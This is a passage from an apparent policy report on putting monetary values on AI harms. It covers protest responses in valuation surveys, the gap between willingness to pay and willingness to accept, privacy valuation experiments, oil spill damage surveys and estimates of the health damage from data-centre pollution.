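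The economist Clive Spash, who worked on both papers, attributes these refusals to a belief in rights. In a later survey on biodiversity, Spash, Urama and colleagues (2009) found that people's ethical beliefs and social attitudes explained their answers far better than income and other standard characteristics. Spash writes in *Biodiversity & Ecosystems* that the World Bank once commissioned a study from him and originally wanted it to disprove his results on refusals.

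The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a related reaction to what he called *taboo trade-offs*, in which money is exchanged for something people hold sacred. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars on saving a child. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. Such people see naming a price in a survey as shameful.

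Estimates of how many people really hold such absolute views are uncertain. *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation* (Veisten, Navrud and Valen, 2006) notes that earlier surveys put the share as high as a quarter, but that it is difficult to tell a strict refusal from a very high value. Someone who rejects $1,000 might accept $1 million, but no survey could make the second offer believable.

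Most economists reply that policymakers make the trade anyway. Suppose a public lender could spend $1 million on an audit that would stop its AI system from wrongly refusing 200 loans to members of a minority. If it declines because of the cost, it has treated preventing each wrongful refusal as worth less than $5,000. Declining to name a figure only makes that judgement harder to see and criticise. People who refuse to name a price also limit what they spend in their own lives. The New Englanders who would not put a dollar value on wildlife gave it an average of $27.58.

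This reply is convincing for budgets, where money spent on one protection is not available for another. But it doesn't show that anyone can buy the right to cause the harm. A city that spends a limited sum on preventing murder has not set a fee for committing murder. The $5,000 also comes from the cost of the audit, so it would change if audits became cheaper, even if the harm to the borrowers stayed the same.

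The usual rule for handling rights-based refusals hides how common they are. The economist A. Myrick Freeman, whom Rankin and Robinson quote, held that analysts must exclude people who think it unethical to state a value, or who claim a right to the good. If the remaining respondents offer $15 on average, the reported average will be $15 whether 5% or 50% of people thought the harm intolerable. Surveys should therefore report the share who refused, and their reasons, next to the average.

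### Which AI harms invite refusal

Researchers have studied protest responses mainly in surveys on the environment, farming and health, so applying their findings to AI takes some guesswork. Refusals seem most likely when the harm violates a right, when an identifiable company caused it, and when victims are asked to pay for something they believe they are owed.

Discrimination meets all three conditions. When a survey asks what people would pay to stop a hiring system from rejecting applicants because of their race, it asks some of them to buy equal treatment. If they refuse, dropping them removes the people the harm affects most. Suppose 10 of 100 respondents belong to the group the system rejects, and 8 of those 10 protest. Dropping those 8 leaves 2 group members among 92 respondents, so the group's share of the sample falls from 10% to about 2%.

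Asking people in a survey what it is worth to prevent a child's death from a harmful chatbot would provoke a similar reaction. Researchers can instead ask parents what they would pay to reduce a small risk to their own child, as they might when buying a car seat. That should reduce the protests, although some parents would still struggle to answer, and others would say that the chatbot's maker should have made it safe.

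Many people trade personal data for free services every day, so they don't treat all of it as beyond price. But they may feel differently about a company that took their medical records without asking. As Faivre and Cen point out, people may have no say over whether their data enters an AI system, and the exposure is in some sense irreversible. If asked what they would pay to regain control of their data, people are likely to answer that it was already theirs. Asking how much compensation they would want fits that belief better, but has its own problems.

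Artists whose work was used to train an AI model without their consent have a similar complaint, but many of them do want to sell. Faivre and Cen describe creators who are exploring licences, renegotiated contracts and data unions. These creators object to having their work taken without permission or payment, not to putting a price on it. Licence fees could therefore provide a value where a survey asking what they would pay to prevent the taking would mostly get protest answers.

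People should be much less likely to refuse on principle to put a price on higher electricity bills, a cancelled series of meetings or a day of lost bookings, because they already think of these losses in money or working hours. A data centre's hum is an intermediate case. People pay for double glazing and quieter streets, so few would call quiet priceless, but many would object to paying for it on a company's behalf. They would be objecting to the charge, and a different way of paying might remove that objection.

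Faivre and Cen question whether some of these harms should have a price at all. They argue that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation, and not only because they are hard to measure. A tax could suggest that a certain amount of violation is acceptable as long as the firm pays, and the firm could then weigh the tax against its expected profit. For other harms, they think the victims' loss so far exceeds any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

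The objection is strong against a tax that replaces a ban. If discriminating earns a lender $3 million and the tax is $2 million, the lender will keep discriminating, and it will be legal. The objection is weaker against damages, because a court can order a lender to compensate the people it wronged while discrimination remains illegal. A regulator can also avoid pricing the violation by setting a standard and then finding the cheapest way to meet it. The regulator would still need to know what each audit costs, but not how much people would pay to be treated fairly.

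## Should a harm be valued by what victims would pay or by what they would accept?

A resident who refuses to pay for quieter fans may still readily name the compensation that would make up for the noise. People usually ask for more in compensation than they offer to pay, often several times more. Choosing between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can therefore change the monetary value assigned to a harm more than the usual corrections for hypothetical bias do.

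### When theory predicts a gap

Economists long expected willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) to be nearly equal, relying on a 1976 proof by Robert Willig that covers changes in prices. When the price of a good rises, people can buy less of it and more of something else, and the two measures differ only because compensation makes a person richer and a payment makes them poorer. Hanemann's *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991) deals with changes in quantity that people can't adjust to, such as the noise level a data centre imposes on everyone nearby. For these changes, the gap also depends on whether the good has substitutes, and Carson and Hanemann explain that WTA can be infinite even if WTP is small.

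Suppose someone earns $50,000, and a harm makes every dollar of income worth less to them by a share *s*. Their WTP to avoid the harm and their WTA to put up with it solve:

50,000 − WTP = 50,000 × (1 − *s*)

(50,000 + WTA) × (1 − *s*) = 50,000

| Share of income's value lost (*s*) | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $505 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $45,000 | $450,000 |

Someone with an income of $50,000 can pay no more than that to avoid a harm, but there is no limit to the compensation they might require to accept it. A good substitute for what the harm takes away removes this gap. If $300 of soundproofing fully restored the quiet, nobody would need to pay more than $300 to avoid the noise or receive more than $300 to accept it, however bad the noise was without soundproofing.

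In this example, WTA is seven times WTP only if the harm destroys 86% of the value of a person's income. The gap would be wider if substitutes were scarcer than the formula assumes, but it is hard to see how that could produce the large ratios that experiments often find for goods worth a few dollars.

### How large the gap is

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP) averaged 7.17, with a median of 2.60. These figures exclude a ratio of 2,858 from an experiment on salmonella. In the typical experiment, people would pay less than $4 for the good.

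| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Getting money or goods sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

The gap between what people would pay and what they would accept wasn't smaller by a statistically significant amount when the money was real, and it was smaller among students than among the general public. Hypothetical questions and undergraduate volunteers therefore don't fully explain it.

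Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed that the gap is larger for public goods than for ordinary private ones, but their ratios were lower than Horowitz and McConnell's, averaging 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. They also found a smaller gap in experiments that reward truthful answers, whereas Horowitz and McConnell had found a larger one.

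### Loss, confusion or refusal

The most widely accepted explanation is *loss aversion*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone selling their quiet counts it as a loss and wants a lot for it, while someone buying quiet counts it as a gain. If loss aversion is the full explanation, a high WTA accurately measures how much the loss hurts.

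Another explanation is that people misunderstand an unfamiliar task. People who are used to haggling may start high when selling and low when buying, even under rules that reward honesty. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that such misconceptions, rather than anything about the goods, produce the gap. Tunçel and Hammitt's finding that the gap shrinks with experience supports this view. Among earlier experiments, Horowitz and McConnell describe five, with about 60 people in all, in which the gap narrowed over repeated rounds, and others in which it didn't. They also point out that people rarely get practice with the environmental decisions for which the gap matters most.

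Uncertainty may also help explain the gap. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* notes that nobody would state different buying and selling prices for a fixed sum of money. But someone who doesn't know whether quiet is worth $10 or $50 to them can avoid a bad deal by offering $10 for it and demanding $50 to give it up. That would make the gap especially large for new harms, including many of AI's.

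Some people who demand a very high price may also be refusing to trade at all, and others refuse openly. Horowitz and McConnell excluded a safety survey in which 81% of people said they would never accept the trade, because an average over the remaining 19% would have meant little. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, suggested that people selling their privacy ask high prices to signal that "their dignity is not for sale", while buyers offer little because they reject the idea that they should have to pay for privacy.

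These explanations call for different responses. Loss aversion is a reason to take seriously the higher figure, which is what victims say they would accept. Confusion is a reason to give people practice before using either figure. If people name a high figure to refuse the trade, that figure isn't a price. Analysts can't tell from most surveys how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

### Who holds the right

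Victims with a right to be free of a harm are owed their WTA, but people may disagree about who has that right. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016), in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, distinguish the present state from the *reference condition*, the state from which people judge gains and losses. After an oil spill, the lake is dirty, but the people living beside it may still regard a clean lake as normal. Those people see a clean-up as partly reversing a loss, so the right question is how much they would accept to go without it.

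The same reasoning applies to the data centre, where the fans are already running but residents remember the quiet. The survey asked whether they would pay $20 for quieter fans, but it could have asked whether they would accept $20 off their bills to leave the fans as they are. At Horowitz and McConnell's median ratio, the benefit would rise from $18 million to about $47 million. A $30 million programme would then pass a cost-benefit test that it fails at $18 million.

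People who feel entitled to something may not be entitled to it. Whittington and colleagues imagine a government that once promised free piped water. Three-quarters of the population have given up on the promise and would pay for a connection. The rest still see free water as their right, so the appropriate measure for them is the compensation they would want for going without it. Adding the two groups' values would give more weight to the people who had kept believing the promise. A government might consider that unfair and use willingness to pay for everyone. Either way, it has to decide who is entitled to what before it can choose the survey question.

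That decision can also determine who ends up holding the right. The economist Ronald Coase famously argued that if bargaining costs little, a right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first. But if sellers want several times what buyers will pay, few rights are sold. Horowitz and McConnell estimate, "roughly speaking", that the public would preserve seven times as much land if it held the development rights than if it had to buy them from landowners. The sevenfold figure is too simple, since the result depends on how much values vary between plots, but the public would plausibly preserve more land if it held the rights. Similarly, requiring AI companies to ask before training on someone's records could have very different results from letting people opt out.

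### Why surveys ask what people would pay

Most surveys ask for willingness to pay (WTP), regardless of who holds the right. The expert panel that advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 1993 recommended this because WTP was the "conservative choice". Whittington and colleagues call the advice "oddly reasoned", since a low estimate is not necessarily accurate.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is hard to measure with a survey. People asked for the least they would accept have little incentive to name their true minimum. WTA questions also get more refusals, in part because an offer of money can look like a bribe. A yes-or-no question about a fixed sum reduces the incentive problem, but respondents still have to believe that someone might pay them. Often nobody intends to, and governments may not want a survey to suggest that compensation is possible. In South Asia, people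 have moved to the sites of announced dams to claim compensation when the reservoir floods their homes.

When the victims hold the right, using WTP mainly benefits whoever causes the harm, because a lower value means a lower tax, smaller damages or a weaker rule. Carson and Hanemann warn that using WTP in such cases can substantially understate losses. It can also bias comparisons of AI's harms and benefits in AI's favour, if researchers measure the benefits by the compensation people ask for losing a chatbot and the harms by what people would pay to avoid them.

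### What personal data is worth

The two measures can be far apart for data privacy. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give access to it. People also asked for more when the survey mentioned health data rather than demographic data. Winegar and Sunstein conclude that policymakers should give "little or no attention" to either figure unless people's lack of information and biases are first corrected.

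The survey was hypothetical, but Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, found a similar pattern with real money. They offered gift cards to women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link its purchases to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest simply chose:

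| Starting position | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Given the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Given the $12 card | 9.7% |

Everyone chose between the same two outcomes, so income and a lack of substitutes, the factors in Hanemann's theory, can't explain the difference between 52.1% and 9.7%. The theory may still explain part of the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept in other studies.

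Acquisti and colleagues calculate a WTA to WTP ratio of 5.47, which later papers on privacy often repeat. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), for instance, uses it as evidence that the gap is larger for privacy than for any other good, although some goods in Horowitz and McConnell's review had higher ratios. The calculation also assumes that privacy was worth exactly $2 to everyone who chose the anonymous card and nothing to everyone else. The experiment shows that five times as many people chose privacy when they already had it, but not how much money any of them would have paid or accepted.

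The experiment also casts doubt on precise-looking values from studies that use only one measure. An earlier study estimated that Americans valued protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of their data at between $30.49 and $44.62. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have less privacy value it less, and so give more of it away. If so, a company that collects data without asking may lower later survey estimates of the harm.

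*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested what 610 people online would pay for privacy. Participants could earn an extra 15 coins, worth 30 cents, by letting an AI shopping assistant use their personal data. But the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. A control group risked losing the same amount through a random surcharge, with no leak. Everyone then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round, under rules that made it best to bid what the label was worth to them.

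People who had used the assistant bid an average of 17.7 coins, compared with 13.6 among those who had not. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign that people will pay for data security. But the control group bid about as much to avoid a plain surcharge, so participants were probably bidding mostly to avoid a financial loss. The label could not be worth more than 15 coins to anyone, so many users must have bid too much. Participants who learned of a leak then raised their bids by about three to four coins, or 6 to 7 cents, while people in the control group who learned of a surcharge hardly changed theirs. This is better evidence of a separate concern for privacy.

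Participants cared more about leaks when the odds were vague. When they knew the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant whether or not their data was at stake. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the control group used it, compared with 42% of those whose answers about their preferences might leak and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might leak. Companies rarely publish the odds of a leak, so the vague version is closer to real life. The experiment didn't measure what people would accept to give up the label, so it can't show whether the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept persists in this setting.

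*Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021) interprets the $5 and $80 figures as evidence that people reject market prices for personal data altogether. In its own experiment, many people refused to put a price on data, and offering them a share of the profits didn't make them more willing. This explanation fits the $80 figure better than it fits the gift card results, where nearly half of the participants who started with privacy sold it for $2.

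A regulator could still use the figures for narrow purposes. If people have no right to a service without tracking, $5 a month is some guide to what they might pay for one. It is a poor guide to what a company owes people whose records it took without permission. The $80 figure is more relevant there because it measures what people would accept, but it is too unreliable to base an award on.

### The price of harm to poor communities

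Income affects both measures. In the formula above, WTP and WTA are both proportional to income, and someone short of money may accept a small sum for a serious harm. Carson and Hanemann note that surveys measure income badly, which tends to hide part of its effect, so the true difference in WTP between rich and poor may be larger than surveys suggest.

Suppose households in one district earn $100,000 and would pay $20 each for quiet, while households in another earn $25,000 and would pay $10. A company charged for its noise at those values would save money by building in the poorer district, even if people there slept just as badly.

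The simplest adjustment is to use one average value for everyone, here $15 if the districts are the same size. Government agencies commonly do this when they value reductions in the risk of death. Another is to multiply each household's value by a *distributional weight*:

weight = (reference income ÷ household income)^*ε*

The exponent *ε* sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With the richer district as the reference and *ε* = 1, a dollar in the poorer district counts four times as much, and quiet there is worth $40 per household instead of $10. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising public spending, the Green Book, used an *ε* of 1.3, which would raise the figure to about $61. In the United States, 2023 guidance from the White House budget office allowed such weights, with an *ε* of 1.4, but the Trump administration ordered it withdrawn in 2025.

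The main objection is that weights can justify spending money on things poor people want less than the money. If quieter fans cost $30 per household and weighting raises the value of quiet from $10 to $40, the fans pass the test, but households that value quiet at $10 would rather have the $30 in cash. Many economists therefore prefer to leave the values alone and help poor people through taxes and benefits, which works only if poor people actually receive the money. Using an average value causes a similar problem when residents pay for the protection themselves, because a $15 charge would be more than the quiet is worth to poorer households. This isn't a problem if the data centre's owner pays and can't pass the cost on through residents' bills.

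## Have survey values stood up in courts and agencies?

Survey values have faced their hardest public test in oil spill cases. In the United States, governments can claim damages on the public's behalf for harm to wildlife and coastline, and the companies that would pay have a strong incentive to dispute the figures. A federal appeals court accepted the survey method in 1989. But the two largest claims, after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 and the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, ended in settlements, so no court ruled on either survey's figure.

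### A fur seal for $15

The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay for damage to public natural resources. The Department of the Interior's 1986 rules for calculating these payments favoured market prices. Officials could count passive-use value only if they could find no use value. By the department's own estimate, a fur seal's value under these rules was $15, the price of its pelt.

In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), states and environmental groups argued that the department's rules undervalued nature, while industry groups objected that the rules allowed contingent valuation surveys. The court agreed with the states on passive-use value and told the department to consider letting officials add up every value they could calculate reliably. It rejected industry's objection to surveys, holding that careful questioning could guard against overstatement.

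The judges decided only that the department's choice of method was reasonable. They didn't examine a particular survey or find that survey figures were accurate. But they upheld a legal presumption in favour of official assessments, so a polluter who disputed a figure had to show it was wrong. A pollution statute created both the presumption and the right to claim. No US official has a comparable statutory power to claim for the damage that AI misinformation does to public debate, so even an excellent survey of that harm would have no obvious use in court.

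### The Exxon Valdez survey

The Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state hired a team to measure what Americans had lost, including the great majority who would never go there. The team prepared for 18 months, running six focus groups and four pilot surveys (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). It then interviewed 1,043 people in person at randomly chosen homes across the country, with a response rate of 75.2%.

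Interviewers spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview describing the spill and a plan to prevent another. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the survey. The share voting yes was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Each person then voted again at a higher or lower price, which narrowed the range for the most they would pay.

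The median household would pay about $30. The team multiplied this by 91 million English-speaking households and reported a total of $2.8 billion to Alaska.

Where theory didn't settle a choice, the team chose the option that would lower the total. It showed no photographs of oiled birds, and it counted "not sure" as no. Using the median instead of the average lowered the total further. The same votes give a Turnbull lower bound on the average of $53.60 per household, or $4.87 billion in total, and a smooth curve fitted to them gives $7.19 billion.

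Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical estimates. Respondents had trouble guessing who was behind the survey, and 42% thought Exxon or the oil companies were. But all respondents read about the same spill, so the survey had no scope test. People who expected worse damage from a future spill did offer more, which Carson and colleagues call suggestive evidence of sensitivity to scope, but those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

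Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on the response and restoration. The governments had good reason to settle for less than the harm because they might have won very little in court. When the ship ran aground, it was unclear whether maritime law would limit damages to the value of the ship and its cargo. The settlement therefore doesn't show that the survey's estimate of $2.8 billion was too high. Settlements in AI cases are weak evidence of harm for similar reasons.

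Exxon's $1 billion settlement nevertheless became a rough official value for preventing a spill. The Coast Guard later introduced escort ships much like those in the survey, and its assessment of the plan valued each prevented spill at roughly the amount of the settlement.

### The Arrow and Solow panel

In 1990, Congress told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write new rules for damages from oil spills. By then, Exxon was paying for research, including the bird survey, into the method's faults. NOAA's chief lawyer asked six experts, led by the Nobel laureates in economics Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge the dispute.

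Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms compelling. They thought the bird survey's flat values were hard to explain as rational choices, and they were persuaded that people overstate what they would pay. But they rejected the view that survey values contain no useful information, and concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". Each side would argue about the figure, and a judge or jury would weigh it with other evidence. They likened its reliability to that of market research on new products and of other damages that courts already allow.

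The panel attached conditions:

- Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, with few refusals.
- The question should be a yes-or-no vote on a programme at a stated cost, and should ask about willingness to pay.
- Respondents should get an accurate description, with reminders of similar undamaged places and of other uses for their money.
- People should be able to decline to vote, and those who do vote should explain why.
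- When a design choice is unclear, researchers should take the option that gives the lower value.

The panel also required researchers to prove that their survey was reliable. It would judge a survey unreliable if the values didn't vary enough with the size of the harm, or if respondents didn't understand the task. Applying its standards to Alaska's survey, the panel found that the team had not sufficiently tested whether respondents believed what they were told about the recovery of Prince William Sound.

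The last condition works better for lawsuits than for setting taxes. The panel hoped that cautious design would offset people's tendency to overstate what they would pay, but it conceded that this might overcorrect and saw no mechanical way to adjust the answers. A low figure is easier to defend against a hostile company in court, but a tax based on a figure that is too low lets too much of the harm continue.

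Critics thought the panel was too generous. Niewijk's *Misleading Quantification* (1994) cites a survey on saving the whooping crane from extinction. Its highest estimate was $149 a year per person, or $27.7 billion a year for all American adults, which is $165 million for each of the 168 cranes alive. The panel had already considered the argument that such totals are absurd and was not convinced, because nobody has a reliable intuition about the right total. Niewijk's better point is that the survey's average ranged from $21 to $149 depending on the details of the statistical model. The researchers called their choice of $130 "a judgment call".

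The panel's main proposal for the future was for the government to carefully value a few reference spills, large and small. People in later surveys would say whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing one of those. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. A similar scale might work for data leaks, with one thoroughly studied leak as the benchmark for others.

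### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, about twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. Kiderra (2017), in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, reports on the survey that the officials responsible for the Gulf's natural resources then commissioned. Richard Carson, who had helped lead Alaska's survey, also helped lead this one.

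The team spent more than three years developing the questionnaire. Interviewers told people that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government acted, then asked them to vote on a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. The team had first sent each household a letter on official government paper to persuade people that their votes mattered.

| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
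| People interviewed | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| Response rate | 75% | 48% |
| Value per household | $30 (median) | $153 (lower bound on average) |
| Total | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Settlement for natural resources | $1 billion | up to $8.8 billion |

This survey included a scope test. One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Another read about these plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles. Support was higher for the larger set at all five prices, and the team reports that its formal tests confirmed the difference. But the estimated value rose only an eighth, from $136 to $153, and the margin of error on that $17 gap is about $18. So although the survey passed the test, it gives little information about how much the extra injuries were worth.

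It also had a fat tail, since 28% of people in the second group still voted yes at $435. The team reported only the lower bound, so it didn't have to guess how much more these people would pay. The 48% response rate is a more serious weakness by the panel's standards, although the team surveyed 1,492 households that had not taken part, to check how they differed.

In April 2016, a judge approved a settlement of $20.8 billion, according to the Department of the Interior's *Historic NRDAR Settlement Reached for Deepwater Horizon Spill*. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees (2016) put the natural resources portion at up to $8.8 billion. The survey played no part in litigation, as Whitehead notes, so BP's lawyers never cross-examined the researchers who conducted it. Carson told Kiderra that the estimates were available before the settlement. They may have strengthened the governments' bargaining position,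 but outsiders can't tell because the negotiations are confidential.

### Who paid for the evidence

Governments paid for both of these surveys, and the oil companies paid for much of the research against the method. Exxon hired prominent economists from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Stanford, and their studies appeared as a book in 1993. BP funded a second book, *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (McFadden and Train, 2017). Its published summary reports "important deficiencies" that raise questions about whether anyone should keep using the method.

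Whitehead charges that the BP book's main purpose was to discredit survey measures of passive-use value in the context of BP's liability for the spill. Its last chapter is a legal opinion urging officials to abandon the method. He writes that abandoning it would benefit only oil companies and other firms that want to avoid paying full compensation. He also discloses that he worked for Florida on a survey meant to support its case against BP.

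Exxon funded experiments that the field needed. Niewijk, who shares the critics' conclusions, says that Exxon obviously hoped for critical results, but that hardly anyone had tested the method directly before, partly because the specialists who used it had little motive to.

Who paid for a study doesn't settle whether its result is right. Whitehead himself praises one study in the BP book. The dispute over another, about whether the parts of a river clean-up add up to the whole, exposed a statistical error of his. He also found that the book's review of scope tests counts one study as a failure, although that study's summary reports a pass. Readers can check such points without knowing who funded whom. Alaska's team may not deserve extra trust for choosing low estimates, because a team that expects hostile lawyers has a selfish reason to be cautious.

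Funding matters more when outsiders can't inspect the work. Alaska's team eventually put its questionnaire and data online. Whitehead says he asked contributors to the BP book for papers they had cited as forthcoming, and they either ignored him or replied without sending one. Arrow and colleagues suggested that both sides in a lawsuit approve a survey's main features in advance and settle disagreements with experiments. AI companies and their critics could do the same before either side knows the result.

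### Everyday use by agencies

Government agencies have also used surveys outside the courts. To find out what people wanted from parks, the US National Park Service hired a firm in the 1950s that predicted demand for unreleased films, according to Carson and Hanemann. California later commissioned a survey on preventing oil spills along its central coast, before any such spill had happened, and used the results in several policy decisions. According to the OECD chapter, policymakers now use such surveys routinely. The chapter cites British guidelines for public policy in general and for the cultural sector.

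For current practice, the chapter cites the recommendations of Johnston and colleagues. These keep much of the panel's approach, including careful testing, a compulsory payment and a single yes-or-no vote for public goods. Unlike the panel, Johnston and colleagues accept that compensation is sometimes the right measure.

Few agencies can afford surveys as good as the best examples. The panel expected that a survey meeting its standards would be worth the cost only after a major spill. An agency that wanted values for twenty AI harms would probably have to use cheaper surveys or borrow figures from other studies. The record of the two oil spill surveys gives little indication of how reliable either would be.

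Some economists would rather agencies did not use survey values. According to the OECD chapter, Jerry Hausman, who edited the Exxon book, wrote in 2012 that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". He would have experts set values instead. Carson and colleagues reply that leaving out passive-use value lets a polluter damage protected places at little or no cost. Their reply is strongest when the other effects of a decision are valued in dollars, because omitting a value then has the same effect as setting it to zero.

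### When a government withdraws a price

Recent American policy on carbon shows how easily governments can change an official price. The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. It comes mainly from models of the climate and the economy, so the objections to surveys largely don't apply to it. The first Trump administration cut the figure from about $50 to between $1 and $7, mostly by counting only damage inside the United States and giving less weight to damage in the distant future. The Biden administration went back to about $50 in 2021, and its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted $190 in 2023.

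In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the group of officials who produced the estimates and withdrew their work. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to leave the estimates out of their decisions unless a law plainly required them. The order criticised the science behind the estimates, but it also called them politicised and without a basis in legislation, and better measurement could not have answered those two objections.

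The EPA went further in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including the deaths avoided, saying that earlier figures had conveyed false precision. This is an objection to measurement, and the usual response to uncertain measurements is to report a range. The agency continued to estimate industry's costs in dollars, so its totals now include what firms spend on cleaner air but not the value of the lives saved.

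A price on an AI harm would be open to the same treatment, especially if the harm fell mostly on people abroad or in the future. Fixing the price in a statute could offer some protection. If Congress passed a tax of $2 per decibel, removing it would take another law. If the law instead tied the tax to an agency's latest estimate, a new administration could cut the rate to almost nothing by changing the estimate, whatever the original survey had found.

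## Which AI harms have been priced without asking people to value them?

Analysts have priced some AI harms without a survey, using evidence such as power plant emissions, electricity auctions and court settlements. This only works when there is something to count, such as a physical quantity or a loss of money in some market. Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of AI harm and the obstacles to measuring each. The right-hand column of the table below adds what an analyst could count for each harm, which in some cases is very little.

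| Harm | Main obstacle to measuring it | What an analyst could count |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for electricity and water | AI's share is hard to separate from other computing | Money: higher bills |
| Replacement of workers | It is hard to tell from ordinary productivity growth | Money: lost earnings |
| Emissions and electronic waste | The damage depends on location and energy source | A physical quantity: tons |
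| Misinformation | The harm is diffuse and hard to trace to a source | Little beyond the time people spend checking |
| Discrimination | Individual cases are hard to observe or link to a system | Some lost wages and loans, but not the indignity |
| Privacy loss | The harm may stay hidden until someone misuses the data | Losses from fraud, but not the loss of privacy itself |
| Cyberattacks | Nobody knows beforehand which capabilities attackers will use | Repairs and stolen money, after an attack |
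| Catastrophe | Its probability and size are speculative | Almost nothing |

The best example is air pollution from generating electricity for data centres. Instruments can measure the pollution, and governments have put a monetary value on deaths from air pollution for decades.

### From electricity to deaths

Pricing this pollution takes five estimates: the electricity a data centre uses, the emissions from generating it, the pollution that reaches people, the extra deaths, and the value of preventing a death. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, makes these estimates for about 2,800 American data centres. To estimate electricity use, Muller multiplies each centre's computing power by an allowance for cooling and other overheads, by the hours in a year, and by 55%, because centres don't run at full capacity. Muller then multiplies the electricity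 use by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the region's power plants, and uses an atmospheric model to estimate how much those emissions raise each county's level of fine particles, which cause most deaths from air pollution.

The extra deaths come from a formula:

extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − exp(−*β* × extra pollution))

Here *β* is how steeply the risk of death rises with pollution, which researchers estimate by following large groups of people for years. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first titled "The Unpaid Toll", uses two values of *β*, about 0.0064 and 0.0113. In a hypothetical county of a million people with 10,000 deaths a year, where data centres add 0.1 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic metre of air, the lower value gives about 6.4 extra deaths a year and the higher one about 11.3. At $10 million per death,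 the damage is about $64 million or $113 million a year.

The two papers also reach different national totals:

| | Han and colleagues | Muller |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |
| Electricity used (million megawatt-hours) | 176 | 251 |
| Damage from air pollution | $6.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| The same, per megawatt-hour | $38 | $18 |
| Damage from greenhouse gases | Not counted | $20 billion |

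Muller covers a later year and 42% more electricity but finds less damage from air pollution. Part of the gap arises because Han and colleagues include illnesses and backup diesel generators, while Muller counts only deaths caused by pollution from electricity generation. Han and colleagues also use emission forecasts that leave out any regulation after May 2018. The choice of mortality study matters at least as much. When Muller uses a study in which deaths rise more steeply with pollution, total damage increases from $24.6 billion to $30.7 billion. Climate damage doesn't change, so the air pollution estimate must more than double, to about $10.7 billion.

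The climate figure is even less settled. It uses the Biden administration's value of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. With the earlier value of about $50, Muller's total falls to $9.9 billion.

News reports and campaigners often quote a figure of $20 billion a year, which is Han and colleagues' forecast for 2028 if data centres grow quickly. It includes about 1,260 deaths. With slower growth, they forecast $11.7 billion and about 700 deaths. Masley's *A crash course on US air pollution* argues that readers easily mistake the estimate for evidence of a major national problem, although some data centres do serious local harm. Han and colleagues' own comparison supports this, as data centres caused about 1.3% of the health damage from burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings in 2023.

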